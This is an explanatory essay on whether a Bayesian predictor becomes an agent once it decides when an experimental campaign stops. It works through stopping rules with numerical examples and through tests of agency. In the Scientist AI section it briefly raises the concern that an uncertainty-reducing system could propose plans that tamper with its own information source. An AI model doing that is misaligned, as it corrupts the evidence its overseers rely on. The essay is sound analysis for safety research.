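# Does Deciding When to Stop Experimenting Make a Predictive AI System an Agent?

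## A system that predicts, and the experiments it helps to run

A predictor is an AI system that takes a question and its context and outputs only a probability for a statement. Asked whether a certain alloy will crack below freezing, it might return 0.7. Some AI safety researchers want to build powerful predictors instead of AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals, because they see the pursuit of goals as a main source of danger in advanced AI. They also want predictors to be useful to science, which needs experiments, usually many in a row.

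A campaign is a series of experiments on one question, each chosen using earlier results. In a project that OpenAI ran with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, the language model GPT-5 proposed experiments on cell-free protein synthesis (making proteins outside living cells), a robotic laboratory carried them out, and the results informed the next proposals. The campaign included more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, and a person or a system chose the number of rounds. GPT-5 isn't strictly a predictor, since it also writes plans and instructions, but the work follows the same pattern as it would with a system that only predicts.

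A stopping rule is a procedure that determines, after each result, whether a series of experiments continues. Whether a predictor acquires a goal of its own by making this decision is an open question. The answer depends largely on what the rule compares and how people trained the predictor.

### Theories, probabilities and the worth of a test

The predictors discussed here are Bayesian. They assign a probability to each of many rival theories and revise those probabilities as data arrive. For example, suppose a tray of seedlings has died and there are two theories, a fungus or a lack of minerals, each with probability 0.5. A laboratory stain turns blue 80 percent of the time if the cause is the fungus and 20 percent of the time if it is not.

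Before the test, the predictor's probability for "the stain will turn blue" is the average of the two theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the stain turns blue, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the fungus theory to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it stays colourless, that probability falls to 0.2.

An experiment's expected information gain is the average amount by which it is predicted to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the theories, which is given in nats (or in bits, with logarithms to base 2). At even odds the entropy is 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit. At 80 to 20 it is 0.500 nats. Both outcomes of the stain test lead to an 80–20 split, one way or the other, so its expected information gain is 0.193 nats. A weaker stain that turns blue 60 percent of the time with the fungus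 and 40 percent without it has an expected gain of only 0.020 nats. A stain that turns blue equally often under both theories has an expected gain of zero.

The expected gain is an average, and a single result can increase uncertainty. Suppose the first stain turned blue and a technician repeats the test on a fresh sample. The expected gain from the second test is 0.126 nats. But if the second stain stays colourless, the two results cancel, the theories return to even odds, and uncertainty rises from 0.500 to 0.693 nats.

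### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design of this kind, called Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and weights each one by how well it accounts for the data and how short it is. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so ten more bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. This average is easy to calculate for two theories about seedlings, but nobody can compute it exactly for all the theories a general system would have to consider, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it.

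This is still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate, and have not yet shown how the methods scale.

They describe the result as non-agentic, meaning that it lacks the combination of goals, intelligence and means of action that makes an agent. They argue, in part, that each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so a well-trained inference machine cannot choose an answer for its effects. They also argue that the system keeps no memory between questions, so the same input always gives the same output. The record of a campaign so far is therefore in the data set, outside the predictor.

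The research cycle starts with existing data that support several competing theories. The system proposes experiments whose outcomes would tell those theories apart, humans perform or simulate them, the new observations join the data set, and the theories get new weights. The same system can also serve as a guardrail, estimating whether a proposed experiment would be harmful or unethical and filtering it out if so.

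There are far too many possible experiments to list and score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate generator to propose them. It would be a GFlowNet, a type of generative model that learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Here the reward is expected information gain. If the generator could propose only the stains described above, and had learned its task perfectly, it would propose the strong stain between nine and ten times as often as the weak one and would never propose the useless one.

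Even the reward is expensive to calculate, since it involves every combination of theory and outcome. So a further network learns to estimate it from made-up examples, in three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The world model supplies a theory relevant to it, drawn according to the theories' current probabilities.
3. The system draws an outcome for the experiment on the assumption that the theory is true.

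The training target is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under the chosen theory to its average probability over all theories. If the fungus theory is chosen and the strong stain is used, a blue result gives ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and a colourless one gives ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. Blue comes up 80 percent of the time under this theory, so the average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, the same figure as before. The mineral theory gives the same average by symmetry. A network that learns to output the average of many such targets has therefore learned expected information gain, and it can score experiments for the generator without working through the combinations each time.

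The generator's reward thus comes from predicted gains on simulated outcomes, not from laboratory results. Bengio and colleagues still see a danger that a system built to reduce uncertainty might propose plans that tamper with the source of the information instead of studying the question. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect. Both the danger and the remedy concern which experiment to run next.

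### What the cycle leaves open

Bengio and colleagues write that after the new observations come in, "the cycle repeats", and they give no rule for ending it. This does little harm in the setting they describe, because humans perform the experiments and can choose to stop. But they also argue that turning predictions into experimental design removes the need for reinforcement learning agents (systems trained by reward to achieve goals) in scientific discovery. If a full experimental campaign also needs a decision that only an agent can make, that claim is doubtful, or at least a human has to stay involved for a reason they do not discuss.

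Expected information gain alone is not enough to decide when to stop experimenting, because there is nearly always something left to learn. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when no available experiment could change the theories' probabilities. If the strong stain turns blue every time, the expected gains from successive tests are 0.193, 0.126 and 0.045 nats, and they keep shrinking without reaching zero.

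The same holds for measurements of a quantity. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) gives a formula for expected information gain when the uncertainty and the measurement errors both follow bell curves. For one unknown quantity whose initial variance equals that of the measurement error, the expected gain from the nth measurement is ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats. That is 0.347 for the first measurement, 0.048 for the tenth and 0.005 for the hundredth. The total gain grows without limit, but very slowly.

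An instruction to pick the most informative experiment will therefore keep returning experiments. A short menu of one-off tests would eventually run out, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires an open-ended AI scientist to be able to invent new interventions and measurements when the existing ones are inadequate, and such a system would not run out. To stop while experiments are still informative, a campaign needs a penalty for each experiment, a limit on their number, or a level of certainty that counts as enough. The probabilities of the theories contain none of these, so they have to come from somewhere else, and most of the dispute about goals is about where they come from.

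Choosing an experiment and choosing to stop are different decisions, even when one program makes both. Shah and Kartik use *select* for finding the experiment that would most reduce the remaining ambiguity, and *resolve* for judging that the ambiguity is small enough to declare the question answered. They add a third decision, *refuse*, for cases where every theory in the collection is wrong. In their view, the selection problem is thoroughly answered in the modern literature on Bayesian experimental design, but resolution has had only a restricted treatment, in older work on telling rival models apart.

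Their experiments also show why the timing of stopping matters. In tests on how drugs move through the body, they included three cases where the true mechanism was missing from the program's collection of theories. The program tentatively settled on one of its theories in early rounds, then withdrew it as further results didn't fit. Stopping in those early rounds would have meant reporting a wrong mechanism, however well the program had chosen each experiment.

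### Who could decide

In the simplest arrangement, a person looks at the results so far and decides when to stop. The Scientist AI cycle allows this without any change, since people are already involved between experiments.

People can also decide in advance when to stop, by setting fixed limits. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) lists such limits for The AI Scientist, a program that automates machine-learning research from the idea to the manuscript. The version that works from human-written templates may run at most five experiments, whatever it learns along the way, with up to four further attempts after an error and a time limit of two hours per experiment.

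A written rule is more flexible because it depends on the results. Shah and Kartik's program exits its loop once the accumulated experiments provide enough information on every point where the rival theories disagree. The researchers define "enough" before the main runs and set a budget in case the program never reaches that threshold.

The system itself could also decide when to stop. OpenAI already describes frontier models that propose experiments, run them, learn from the results "and decide what to do next", and it is a short step from there to deciding that no more experiments are needed. A predictor returns probabilities rather than decisions, so this could be set up in more than one way. A scaffold, the ordinary program around the predictor, could request the probability that another experiment would change the conclusion, and end the campaign when that probability falls below a set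 threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns any agency that the system needs to surrounding code of this sort. Alternatively, a developer could train a system to issue the stopping decisions directly, with a reward for campaigns that turn out well. People might describe both arrangements as "the AI decides when to stop", but the two may deserve quite different answers to the question of whether the system is an agent.

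The choice between these arrangements is now a practical one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's systems can now carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still judge which ideas and results to pursue, but the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Someone who oversees many campaigns at once has an obvious reason to let the system decide when to end them.

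Choosing the experiments and deciding when to stop are separate decisions. A person can pick every experiment while the system determines when to stop, or a generator can pick every experiment in a campaign whose length a person fixed on the first day. One could object that a generator which favours informative experiments already has a goal, so the stopping decision comes too late to matter. The generator may have one, but we can still isolate the effect of the stopping decision by holding the choice of experiments constant. Suppose a campaign draws on the probabilities of a predictor whose training gave it no goals, and the predictor, or a rule that uses its probabilities, is now allowed to determine when the campaign ends. Does that change alone make the predictor, or the larger system around it, goal-directed, in the sense that it chooses its outputs because of the outcomes they are expected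 to bring about?

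## Four kinds of stopping rule, from a fixed count to full planning

Whether a stopping decision needs a goal depends on what the decision takes into account. Stopping rules range from those that use only a count of the experiments so far to those that weigh every course the campaign might still take. Four rules cover most of this range: the fixed budget, the threshold rule, the one-step rule and the full-horizon rule.

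The theory behind them began in statistics. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, traces its foundations to a 1945 paper by Abraham Wald. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two theories as results arrive and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough. In the seedling example, each blue stain multiplies the odds of a fungus by four and each colourless result divides them by four. An experimenter who wanted odds of 16 to 1 would stop once one kind of result led the other by two, which could take two tests or twenty.

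Wald's experimenter decides beforehand how strong the evidence must be. Later researchers asked how much evidence is worth collecting. According to Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick gave that question a Bayesian treatment in 1948, and Snell extended the theory in 1952 to stopping problems outside statistics. For example, someone selling a house gets a new offer and pays another day's expenses each day, and must decide whether to accept or wait. The subject grew quickly in the 1960s, after *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications* (Chow and Robbins, 1961) introduced a condition under which looking one step ahead is enough to decide whether to stop.

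Ferguson defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations with known probabilities and a payoff for stopping after each one. A stopping rule may use only the observations made so far. In a campaign, the observations are experimental results, and a natural payoff is the information gained minus the cost of the experiments. All four rules fit the definition, but the fixed budget and the threshold rule do not use the payoff once someone has set them.

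### One measurement problem, four rules

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure one unknown quantity, such as the melting point of a new alloy. The predictor's starting uncertainty and the independent error in each measurement both follow bell curves with variance 1, in suitable units. Each measurement costs as much as the laboratory's funders would pay for 0.05 nats of information, so they would rather skip any measurement expected to yield less.

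With bell curves, precision (one divided by the variance) simply adds up. The starting uncertainty contributes a precision of 1 and so does each measurement, so after n measurements the remaining variance is

v(n) = 1 / (n + 1).

Shah and Kartik's formula then gives the expected gain from the next measurement:

g(n) = ½ ln( v(n) / v(n+1) ) = ½ ln( (n + 2) / (n + 1) ).

A fixed budget ends the campaign at a number N that someone chose beforehand:

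stop when n = N.

A fixed budget stops the work after a set number of experiments, without looking ahead or considering the results. The five-experiment cap in The AI Scientist is a fixed budget. In the alloy example, a budget of 9 ends the campaign after nine measurements.

A threshold rule ends the campaign when a measure of present uncertainty crosses a preset level δ. With variance as the measure, the rule is:

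stop at the first n where v(n) ≤ δ.

This rule uses the predictor's probabilities, but only the current ones, so it also looks zero experiments ahead. A threshold of 0.1 ends the campaign after nine measurements, because v(9) = 1/10. Wald's test is a threshold rule that uses the odds between two theories, and Shah and Kartik's program also has a threshold rule.

A one-step rule compares stopping now with running exactly one more experiment and then stopping. If Y(n) is the payoff for stopping after n experiments, the rule is:

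stop at the first n where Y(n) ≥ E[ Y(n+1) | results so far ],

where E stands for the expected value. When the payoff is information minus a constant cost c, this simplifies to stopping when g(n) ≤ c. The rule needs the predictor's probabilities for the results of the next experiment, and it looks no further than that. In the example, the ninth measurement brings 0.053 nats, which is more than it costs, and the tenth would bring 0.048, which is less. The one-step rule therefore stops after nine.

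A full-horizon rule compares stopping now with the best continuation over all the experiments that remain. If at most N are possible, the value of the position after n experiments is

V(n) = max( Y(n), E[ V(n+1) | results so far ] ), with V(N) = Y(N),

and the rule is:

stop at the first n where Y(n) ≥ E[ V(n+1) | results so far ].

The right-hand side is the continuation value, the expected total reward of going on if the same rule makes the later choices. To calculate it, a program has to predict the results of future experiments and its own decisions after each one. Predicting its own decisions will matter for the question of agency. The calculation works backwards, finding the value of every position at the last stage, using those values to calculate the values one stage earlier, and so on back to the present.

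For the alloy, the payoff after n measurements is ½ ln(n + 1) − 0.05n. It is 0.699 nats after eight measurements, peaks at 0.701 after nine, and falls to 0.699 after ten and further after that. With an allowance of 100 measurements, for example, the full-horizon rule also stops after nine.

The peak is quite flat. Five measurements would yield 0.646 nats and fifteen would yield 0.636, both more than 90 percent of the maximum. A person who chose the number of measurements by rough judgement would lose little here, so a more elaborate rule is justified only where that judgement is badly off or where the right number depends on the results.

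### Changing the noise

In the example so far, someone had chosen the budget and the threshold to suit the instrument. Suppose the laboratory now uses a less precise instrument, whose errors have variance 4, but keeps the same stopping rules. Each measurement adds only ¼ to the precision, so the variance after n measurements is 4 / (n + 4) and the next measurement provides ½ ln( (n + 5) / (n + 4) ) nats of information.

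The budget still ends the campaign after nine measurements. The threshold rule now takes 36, because the variance doesn't fall to 0.1 until then. The one-step and full-horizon rules stop after six, when the expected gain from the next measurement drops from 0.053 to 0.048 nats. With a better instrument instead, whose error variance is ¼, the threshold rule would stop after three measurements and the one-step and full-horizon rules after ten. The table gives the number of measurements under each rule, with the payoff after costs in brackets.

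| Rule | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 | Noise variance ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 9 | 9 (0.701) | 9 (0.139) | 9 (1.355) |
| Variance threshold of 0.1 | 9 (0.701) | 36 (−0.649) | 3 (1.132) |
| One-step rule | 9 (0.701) | 6 (0.158) | 10 (1.357) |
| Full-horizon rule | 9 (0.701) | 6 (0.158) | 10 (1.357) |

The threshold rule does worst in both new situations, measuring too much with the poor instrument and too little with the good one. With the poor instrument it gains 1.151 nats at a cost of 1.8, so the laboratory would have done better to measure nothing. With the good instrument it stops while further measurements are still worth their cost. A threshold fixes the amount of certainty and lets the cost vary, which is reasonable when that certainty is required, as by a safety standard, but wasteful when the threshold was only a guess about where measuring would stop being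 worthwhile. The fixed budget does better than one might expect because, as already explained, the payoff is flat near its peak.

Changing the penalty per measurement would also not affect when the budget and threshold rules stop. With the original instrument and a penalty of 0.1 nats per measurement, the one-step and full-horizon rules would stop after four measurements.

These comparisons assume that the predictor knows the new noise level. If it still assumed a noise variance of 1, all four rules would stop after nine measurements with the poor instrument. The threshold rule would then report a variance of 0.1, but the estimate's average squared error would be 0.37. Looking further ahead does not protect against wrong probabilities, because the one-step and full-horizon rules get their forecasts from the same predictor.

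### When one step is enough

The one-step and full-horizon rules had to agree in every column of the table because the alloy problem is monotone. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule would end the campaign, that rule would also end it at every later stage, whatever the results in between.

In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of his textbook, Ferguson proves that the one-step rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a limited number of experiments. The proof works backwards from the limit. Suppose the one-step rule would stop now. By monotonicity, it would also stop at every later stage, including the one where only one experiment is left. At that stage, the one-step comparison covers every option, so stopping is optimal and the position is worth its payoff for stopping. One stage earlier, the next position is therefore worth only its payoff for stopping,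 so the one-step comparison again covers every option. Repeating this argument back to the present shows that stopping now is optimal.

The alloy measurements satisfy the condition because each one provides less information than the one before, and this gain doesn't depend on the readings. A surprising reading changes the estimate but not how quickly the variance shrinks. Once a measurement would provide less than 0.05 nats, every later one would provide even less, so no series of further measurements would gain enough information to justify making them.

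Without a limit on the number of experiments, the result needs a further condition. In one of Ferguson's counterexamples, the reward for stopping after n steps is 1/(n + 1) and the reward for never stopping is 2. Each step lowers the reward for stopping, so the one-step rule stops immediately and gets 1, although never stopping would give twice as much. Ordinary campaigns don't have this structure. They have a finite list of theories and a constant charge per experiment, so the total information is bounded while the total charge keeps growing, which is enough for Ferguson's theorem to apply.

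His proofreading example shows that the best plan may not depend on what happens along the way. A manuscript contains an unknown number of misprints, which follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with mean λ, and each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability p. After n readings, the next one should catch λp(1 − p)ⁿ misprints on average, however many the earlier readings found. If λ is 100, p is one half and a reading costs as much as five undetected misprints, the first five readings should catch 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 misprints on average, so the optimal rule is to read four times. The full-horizon calculation therefore gives a fixed number of readings, which an editor could set before starting.

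In the alloy example too, an observer who saw only that the laboratory stopped after nine measurements could not tell which of the four rules it had used. The monotone case approach is still in use, and *Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems* (2017) points to recent problems whose solutions rely directly on it.

### When one step is too few

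Many problems, including the seedling tests, are not monotone. Suppose each stain test carries a penalty of 0.05 nats and blue results have just moved two ahead, so the odds of a fungus are 16 to 1. Another test would yield 0.045 nats on average, slightly less than the penalty, so the one-step rule ends the campaign.

Under the full-horizon rule, testing continues. The next stain has a 23.5 percent chance of staying colourless, which would bring the odds back to 4 to 1 and make further testing worthwhile. From there, testing until the odds again reach 16 to 1 in either direction has an average net value of 0.180 nats. This possibility adds 0.235 × 0.180 = 0.042 nats to the value of one more test, which is more than the 0.005 nats by which the test fell short. The one-step rule omits this value because it treats the next result as the last, even if that result would make further testing worthwhile.

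Ferguson gives a case where looking even two steps ahead is not enough. An observer wants to estimate how often a rare event occurs and expects about one event per hundred observations. At a certain cost per observation, the one-step and two-step rules both stop before making any observation. But it is better to make one observation and, if the event occurs, continue to the 41st. That first observation is valuable mainly because of the small chance that it will show the event, which would make a long run of observations worthwhile.

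The failure is clearest when experiments are informative only in combination. Suppose a clinic gives a drug to one of two groups of patients and a placebo to the other, and labels the groups X and Y at random. The drug is equally likely to help or harm. Test A is to open the sealed record of which group got the drug. Test B is to compare the groups to see which one did better.

Test A alone gives no information about whether the drug helps. Neither does test B, because if nobody knows what group X received, "group X did better" is equally likely whether or not the drug helps. Test B reveals the answer combined with the key by exclusive-or, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Each test alone yields 0 bits about the answer, but together they yield 1, which settles the question.

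Suppose each test carries a penalty of 0.2 bits. The one-step rule compares a gain of 0 with this penalty and stops at once, for a total reward of zero. The full-horizon rule works backwards. After test A, test B would bring 1 bit minus the 0.2 penalty, so that position is worth 0.8 bits. Subtracting the penalty for test A leaves 0.6 bits for the whole campaign, so the rule proceeds with test A. The problem is not monotone, because the one-step rule stops before test A but would continue if test A had already been run.

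The one-step rule fails here partly because it counts only information about the drug. If it also counted information about the key, test A alone would bring a full bit and the rule would run both tests. But a rule that counted all information would also run tests for keys that don't help answer any question of interest. A longer fixed look-ahead solves this case but fails in others. If the answer were split in the same way across four tests, so that any three revealed nothing about it, a rule looking three steps ahead would stop immediately and miss a net gain of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits.

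If the predictor's probabilities are right, a one-step rule may end a campaign too early but never too late. When the rule favours continuing, at least one plan (run one more experiment, then stop) beats stopping now, so continuing is optimal. Ferguson shows that the same holds for a rule that looks any fixed number of steps ahead. A threshold rule can stop too early or too late, as the two changes of instrument showed.

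Ferguson also judges one-step rules generally quite good, and two-step and three-step rules often better. These rules take far less computation than full planning. With ten possible results per experiment and twenty experiments, a complete backward calculation has to cover 10²⁰ possible histories unless the problem has structure that lets a program group them.

### Learning the continuation value

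One way around this is to approximate the continuation value. In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025, revised 2026), Cheng and Huan train one neural network to choose experiments and another to estimate the value of continuing. The reward is the information gained minus the cost of the experiments. They measure the information gained by how far the final probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The average of this measure is the expected information gain.

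Their central theorem covers any fixed method of choosing experiments. It states that the best policy stops exactly when the reward for stopping is at least as large as the expected continuation value. In their notation, with s(k) for the state of the campaign after k experiments, the condition is

r_T(s(k)) ≥ E[ r(k) + V(k+1) ],

where r_T is the reward for stopping, r(k) is the immediate reward from the next experiment and V(k+1) is the value of the position it leads to. The state includes the results so far and any physical facts that affect later experiments, such as the position of a sensor. This is the full-horizon rule again, and the proof is the same backward reasoning. What Cheng and Huan claim as new is a general framework that optimises the stopping decision and the choice of experiments together, using information as the reward.

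A second theorem compares a reward that arrives all at the end of a campaign with one that arrives in instalments after each experiment. Each policy's expected total is the same under both schedules, so the best policies are also the same. With instalments, stopping brings no further reward, so the rule is to stop when no continuation is expected to bring more than it costs.

Cheng and Huan call threshold rules myopic because they leave out the value of future experiments. Ferguson uses the same word for the one-step rule. Cheng and Huan show three campaigns with a threshold of 1.8 on accumulated reward. One crosses it after a single experiment and misses higher rewards later, another never crosses it and continues past its peak, and a third stops near its peak by luck. The illustration is a little unfair to threshold rules, since nobody can recognise a peak until later results come in. A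 full-horizon rule would also stop some campaigns in the wrong place, and is better only on average.

Measured comparisons come from three simulated problems. The simplest resembles the alloy example. An instrument multiplies an unknown quantity by a setting between 0.1 and 3, then reads the result with an error variance of 1. The quantity has a starting variance of 9. The best setting is always 3, so the payoff after n experiments is ½ ln(1 + 81n) minus the costs, and the problem can be solved exactly.

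| Experiments | No cost | Cost 0.25 each | Cost 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 1.89 | 0.89 |

With no penalty for experiments and a maximum of three, the trained system learned to run all three and reached the best possible reward, while threshold rules stopped too early and earned less. With a penalty of 0.5 per experiment, it learned to stop after one, earning 1.70 nats instead of the 1.25 it would have earned by running all three. With a penalty of 0.25 and a maximum of four, stopping after two is best and earns 0.15 nats more than running all four. The system came close to that optimum, though stopping after one, two or three experiments makes little difference to the reward in this setting.

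These gains are measured against a budget that nobody had adjusted to the cost. As in the alloy example, the readings don't affect how much information the next experiment will provide, so the optimal policy is a fixed number of experiments, and a well-chosen budget earns exactly the same reward. The one-step rule would also earn it, because the second experiment provides 0.34 nats and the third 0.20, so at a cost of 0.25 the rule stops after two. The benchmark therefore confirms that the training method works, but gives no reason to prefer full planning to a simpler rule that accounts for cost.

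In the second problem, the observation depends nonlinearly on the unknown quantity, so surprising readings do change the value of continuing. With a penalty of 0.5 per experiment, the trained system stopped after about one experiment. A rule with a threshold of 1.6 stopped after about two and received a lower reward. With a maximum of five experiments and a penalty of 0.2 each, the system stopped after about two, and neighbouring stopping points again had similar rewards.

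Planning ought to matter most in the third problem. A mobile sensor can take at most four measurements to locate a source of pollution, while the pollutant spreads and drifts across a square area. Every move limits where the sensor can go next, so a move that reveals little now may make a later measurement valuable. This is a milder version of the drug trial with the sealed key. When measurements carried no penalty, the trained system used all four. With a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, the best-trained policy stopped after slightly more than three on average, and in the 2025 version of the paper it scored higher than a policy that always took four. Less careful training produced policies that stopped too early, which bears on the incentives discussed later.

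Cheng and Huan also tried a cost that grows with the distance the sensor moves. The trained policies then stopped after an average of 3.6 to 3.7 measurements, made shorter moves, and again did better than the threshold rule. How much better is less clear, because the paper plots the threshold rules' rewards without tabulating them. The advantage also depends on the thresholds they chose. In the alloy example, a threshold that suited the instrument lost nothing.

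In all three problems, the simulated results came from the same kind of model that the system used to interpret them. This is a fair way to compare stopping rules, but it doesn't test what happens when the true mechanism is missing from the program's theories, as it was in Shah and Kartik's drug tests. A continuation value calculated from the wrong theories could be off by any amount.

Cheng and Huan also compared their system with a general-purpose reinforcement learning method that had to learn stopping through reward, as one more action. They used the simplest problem, in which experiments were free and continuing was always the right choice. The general method did not reliably learn to continue, and it earned less than their system. Their system does not learn a separate stopping action. It estimates the continuation value and stops when the comparison in the theorem favors stopping.

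## What would make a stopping decision agentic: four tests

A system that weighs stopping against continuing, as Cheng and Huan's does, looks like an agent in a way that a fixed budget of nine does not, although the fixed budget ended the alloy campaign at the same point as full planning did. To explain the difference, we need a definition of agency precise enough to apply to a stopping rule. AI safety researchers have proposed several, which don't always agree.

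Four tests of agency are useful here. The preference test is whether a system prefers some outcomes to others; the causal test is whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects; the predictive test is whether assuming it has a goal helps to predict its behaviour; and the mechanism test is whether it searches internally for the best option.

### The preference test

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment, which means preferring one outcome to another when everything else about them is equal. A system is agentic if it has all three, and in their view removing any one would prevent most ways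 of losing control of it.

A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log likelihood (a score that rewards high probabilities for what actually happened) is not goal-directed, because that score is regarded as a natural consequence of making observations. But a classifier that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference.

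A stopping rule based on information breaks the symmetry between more and less uncertainty, because it favours less, but it doesn't break the symmetry between theories. Swapping the labels "fungus" and "minerals" in the seedling example would change neither the entropy nor the expected gain from the stain test. A rule that required odds of 16 to 1 to conclude "fungus" but only 4 to 1 to conclude "minerals" would break the symmetry between theories, much as the lopsided classifier does.

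A laboratory that knows the answer is a different state of the world from one that doesn't, and the one-step and full-horizon rules use up materials and instrument time to reach the first. Log likelihood also rewards certainty, since a classifier scores best when it is confident and right, and Bengio and colleagues don't count that as a goal. A stopping rule differs because it determines whether the next observation happens, whereas a classifier doesn't control which data it receives.

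The penalty for each experiment strengthens the case for calling this a preference. No amount of data about alloys can show whether the penalty should be 0.05 or 0.1 nats, yet the system takes nine measurements at 0.05 and four at 0.1. Bengio and colleagues characterise a goal as an arbitrary choice of what to value, and the size of the penalty is such a choice. People set the penalty, but that doesn't rule it out as a goal, because people also gave the chess program its goal of winning.

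The one-step and full-horizon rules therefore have a preference on this account, although it is mild and neutral about which theory is true. The threshold rule is harder to classify. Its campaigns tend to end with low uncertainty, but it only compares the present uncertainty with a number and never ranks outcomes. The fixed budget doesn't rank outcomes either, and it stops without checking the uncertainty.

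Where the preference is located also matters. Bengio and colleagues accept that a program can use a language model in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into each prompt, even if training gave the model no goals. By the same reasoning, a predictor combined with a stopping rule can have a preference about how much experimentation a given amount of information is worth, even if the predictor alone has none.

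They add that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of what it values to pursue it. A campaign has such a state. The scaffold stores the price or the threshold, and each result goes into the data set that the predictor uses next. They also warn that feeding a system's outputs and new observations back into its queries can turn it into an agent, and a campaign does feed back the observations. Still, they present a persistent state as something a goal needs, not as proof of one, and even a laboratory notebook has a persistent state without pursuing anything.

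A stopping rule has very limited affordances, even if it has a preference and a persistent state. If a campaign can include at most 100 experiments, the rule can produce only 101 different lengths, or less than 7 bits of choice. A chess program has more choice than that in its first two moves. A full-horizon rule attached to a powerful predictor would therefore be only slightly agentic, because it would combine a lot of intelligence with a mild preference and almost no freedom of action. The system would be more agentic if it also chose the experiments.

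### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the mapping from what they observe to what they do) if their actions affected the world differently. Its example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

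They turn this idea into an experiment by distinguishing what happens on one occasion from the mechanism behind it. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. There are two steps:

1. The experimenter changes a mechanism, for example by putting the cheese mostly on the left, and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, its policy has responded.
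2. The experimenter repeats the change after disconnecting the mouse's choices from its movements. If the response disappears, the mouse had changed its policy because of what its choices would bring about.

Switching to the noisier instrument in the alloy example is a change of this kind because it alters how much another measurement reduces the uncertainty. The fixed budget fails the test because it stays at nine measurements, a number that was right for the original instrument just as the rock's size was right for the pipe.

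The threshold rule follows the same policy with both instruments, which is to measure if the variance is above 0.1 and otherwise stop. It goes from 9 measurements to 36 because the conditions change, so the increase does not make it pass the test.

The one-step rule does change its policy. If two laboratories have both reached a variance of 0.2, one with the original instrument and one with the noisy one, the next measurement would yield 0.091 nats in the first and 0.024 in the second. The penalty per measurement is 0.05 in both, so the rule continues in the first laboratory and stops in the second, although their present uncertainty is identical. The full-horizon rule does the same.

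For the second step, suppose a fault erases every reading before anyone can record it, and the predictor has been given this information. Another measurement would add no information, so the one-step and full-horizon rules stop immediately, whatever the noise level. Both rules pass because they no longer respond to noise once measuring can't change what the laboratory knows. The threshold rule would keep measuring until someone intervened, because the variance would never fall.

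The threshold rule behaves like a thermostat, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as a borderline case. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition. But the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training but would have been different if trained in a different environment.

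This distinction affects which stopping rules pass. A manager who had known about the noisy instrument would have set a budget of six, so the manager and the budget together pass the test. The full-horizon rule passes on its own if a program recalculates the continuation value from the predictor's current forecasts. A neural network that had learned the continuation values for one instrument, as in Cheng and Huan's method, would keep using them with another instrument until someone retrained it, so it would fail on its own but pass together with its training process.

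Kenton and colleagues think that a test for goal-directed behaviour should often consider how the system was created. For stopping rules written by people, this makes the test too easy to pass, because almost any carefully chosen budget would qualify and the result would mainly describe the people who chose it. The creation process matters more when an AI system is trained, because rewarding stopping decisions for their results might give the system a goal. One proposed safeguard is consequence-invariant training, which never favours a candidate predictor for the effects its predictions would have once deployed.

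The causal test can also distinguish a predictor from its scaffold. Suppose the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that running one more experiment would change the conclusion, and continues when that probability is high. A programmer then reverses the rule, so that a high probability ends the campaign. A predictor that only reports its probability would give the same answer as before, even though the answer now has the opposite effect. The predictor would therefore fail the test, although the full system could have passed it before the reversal.

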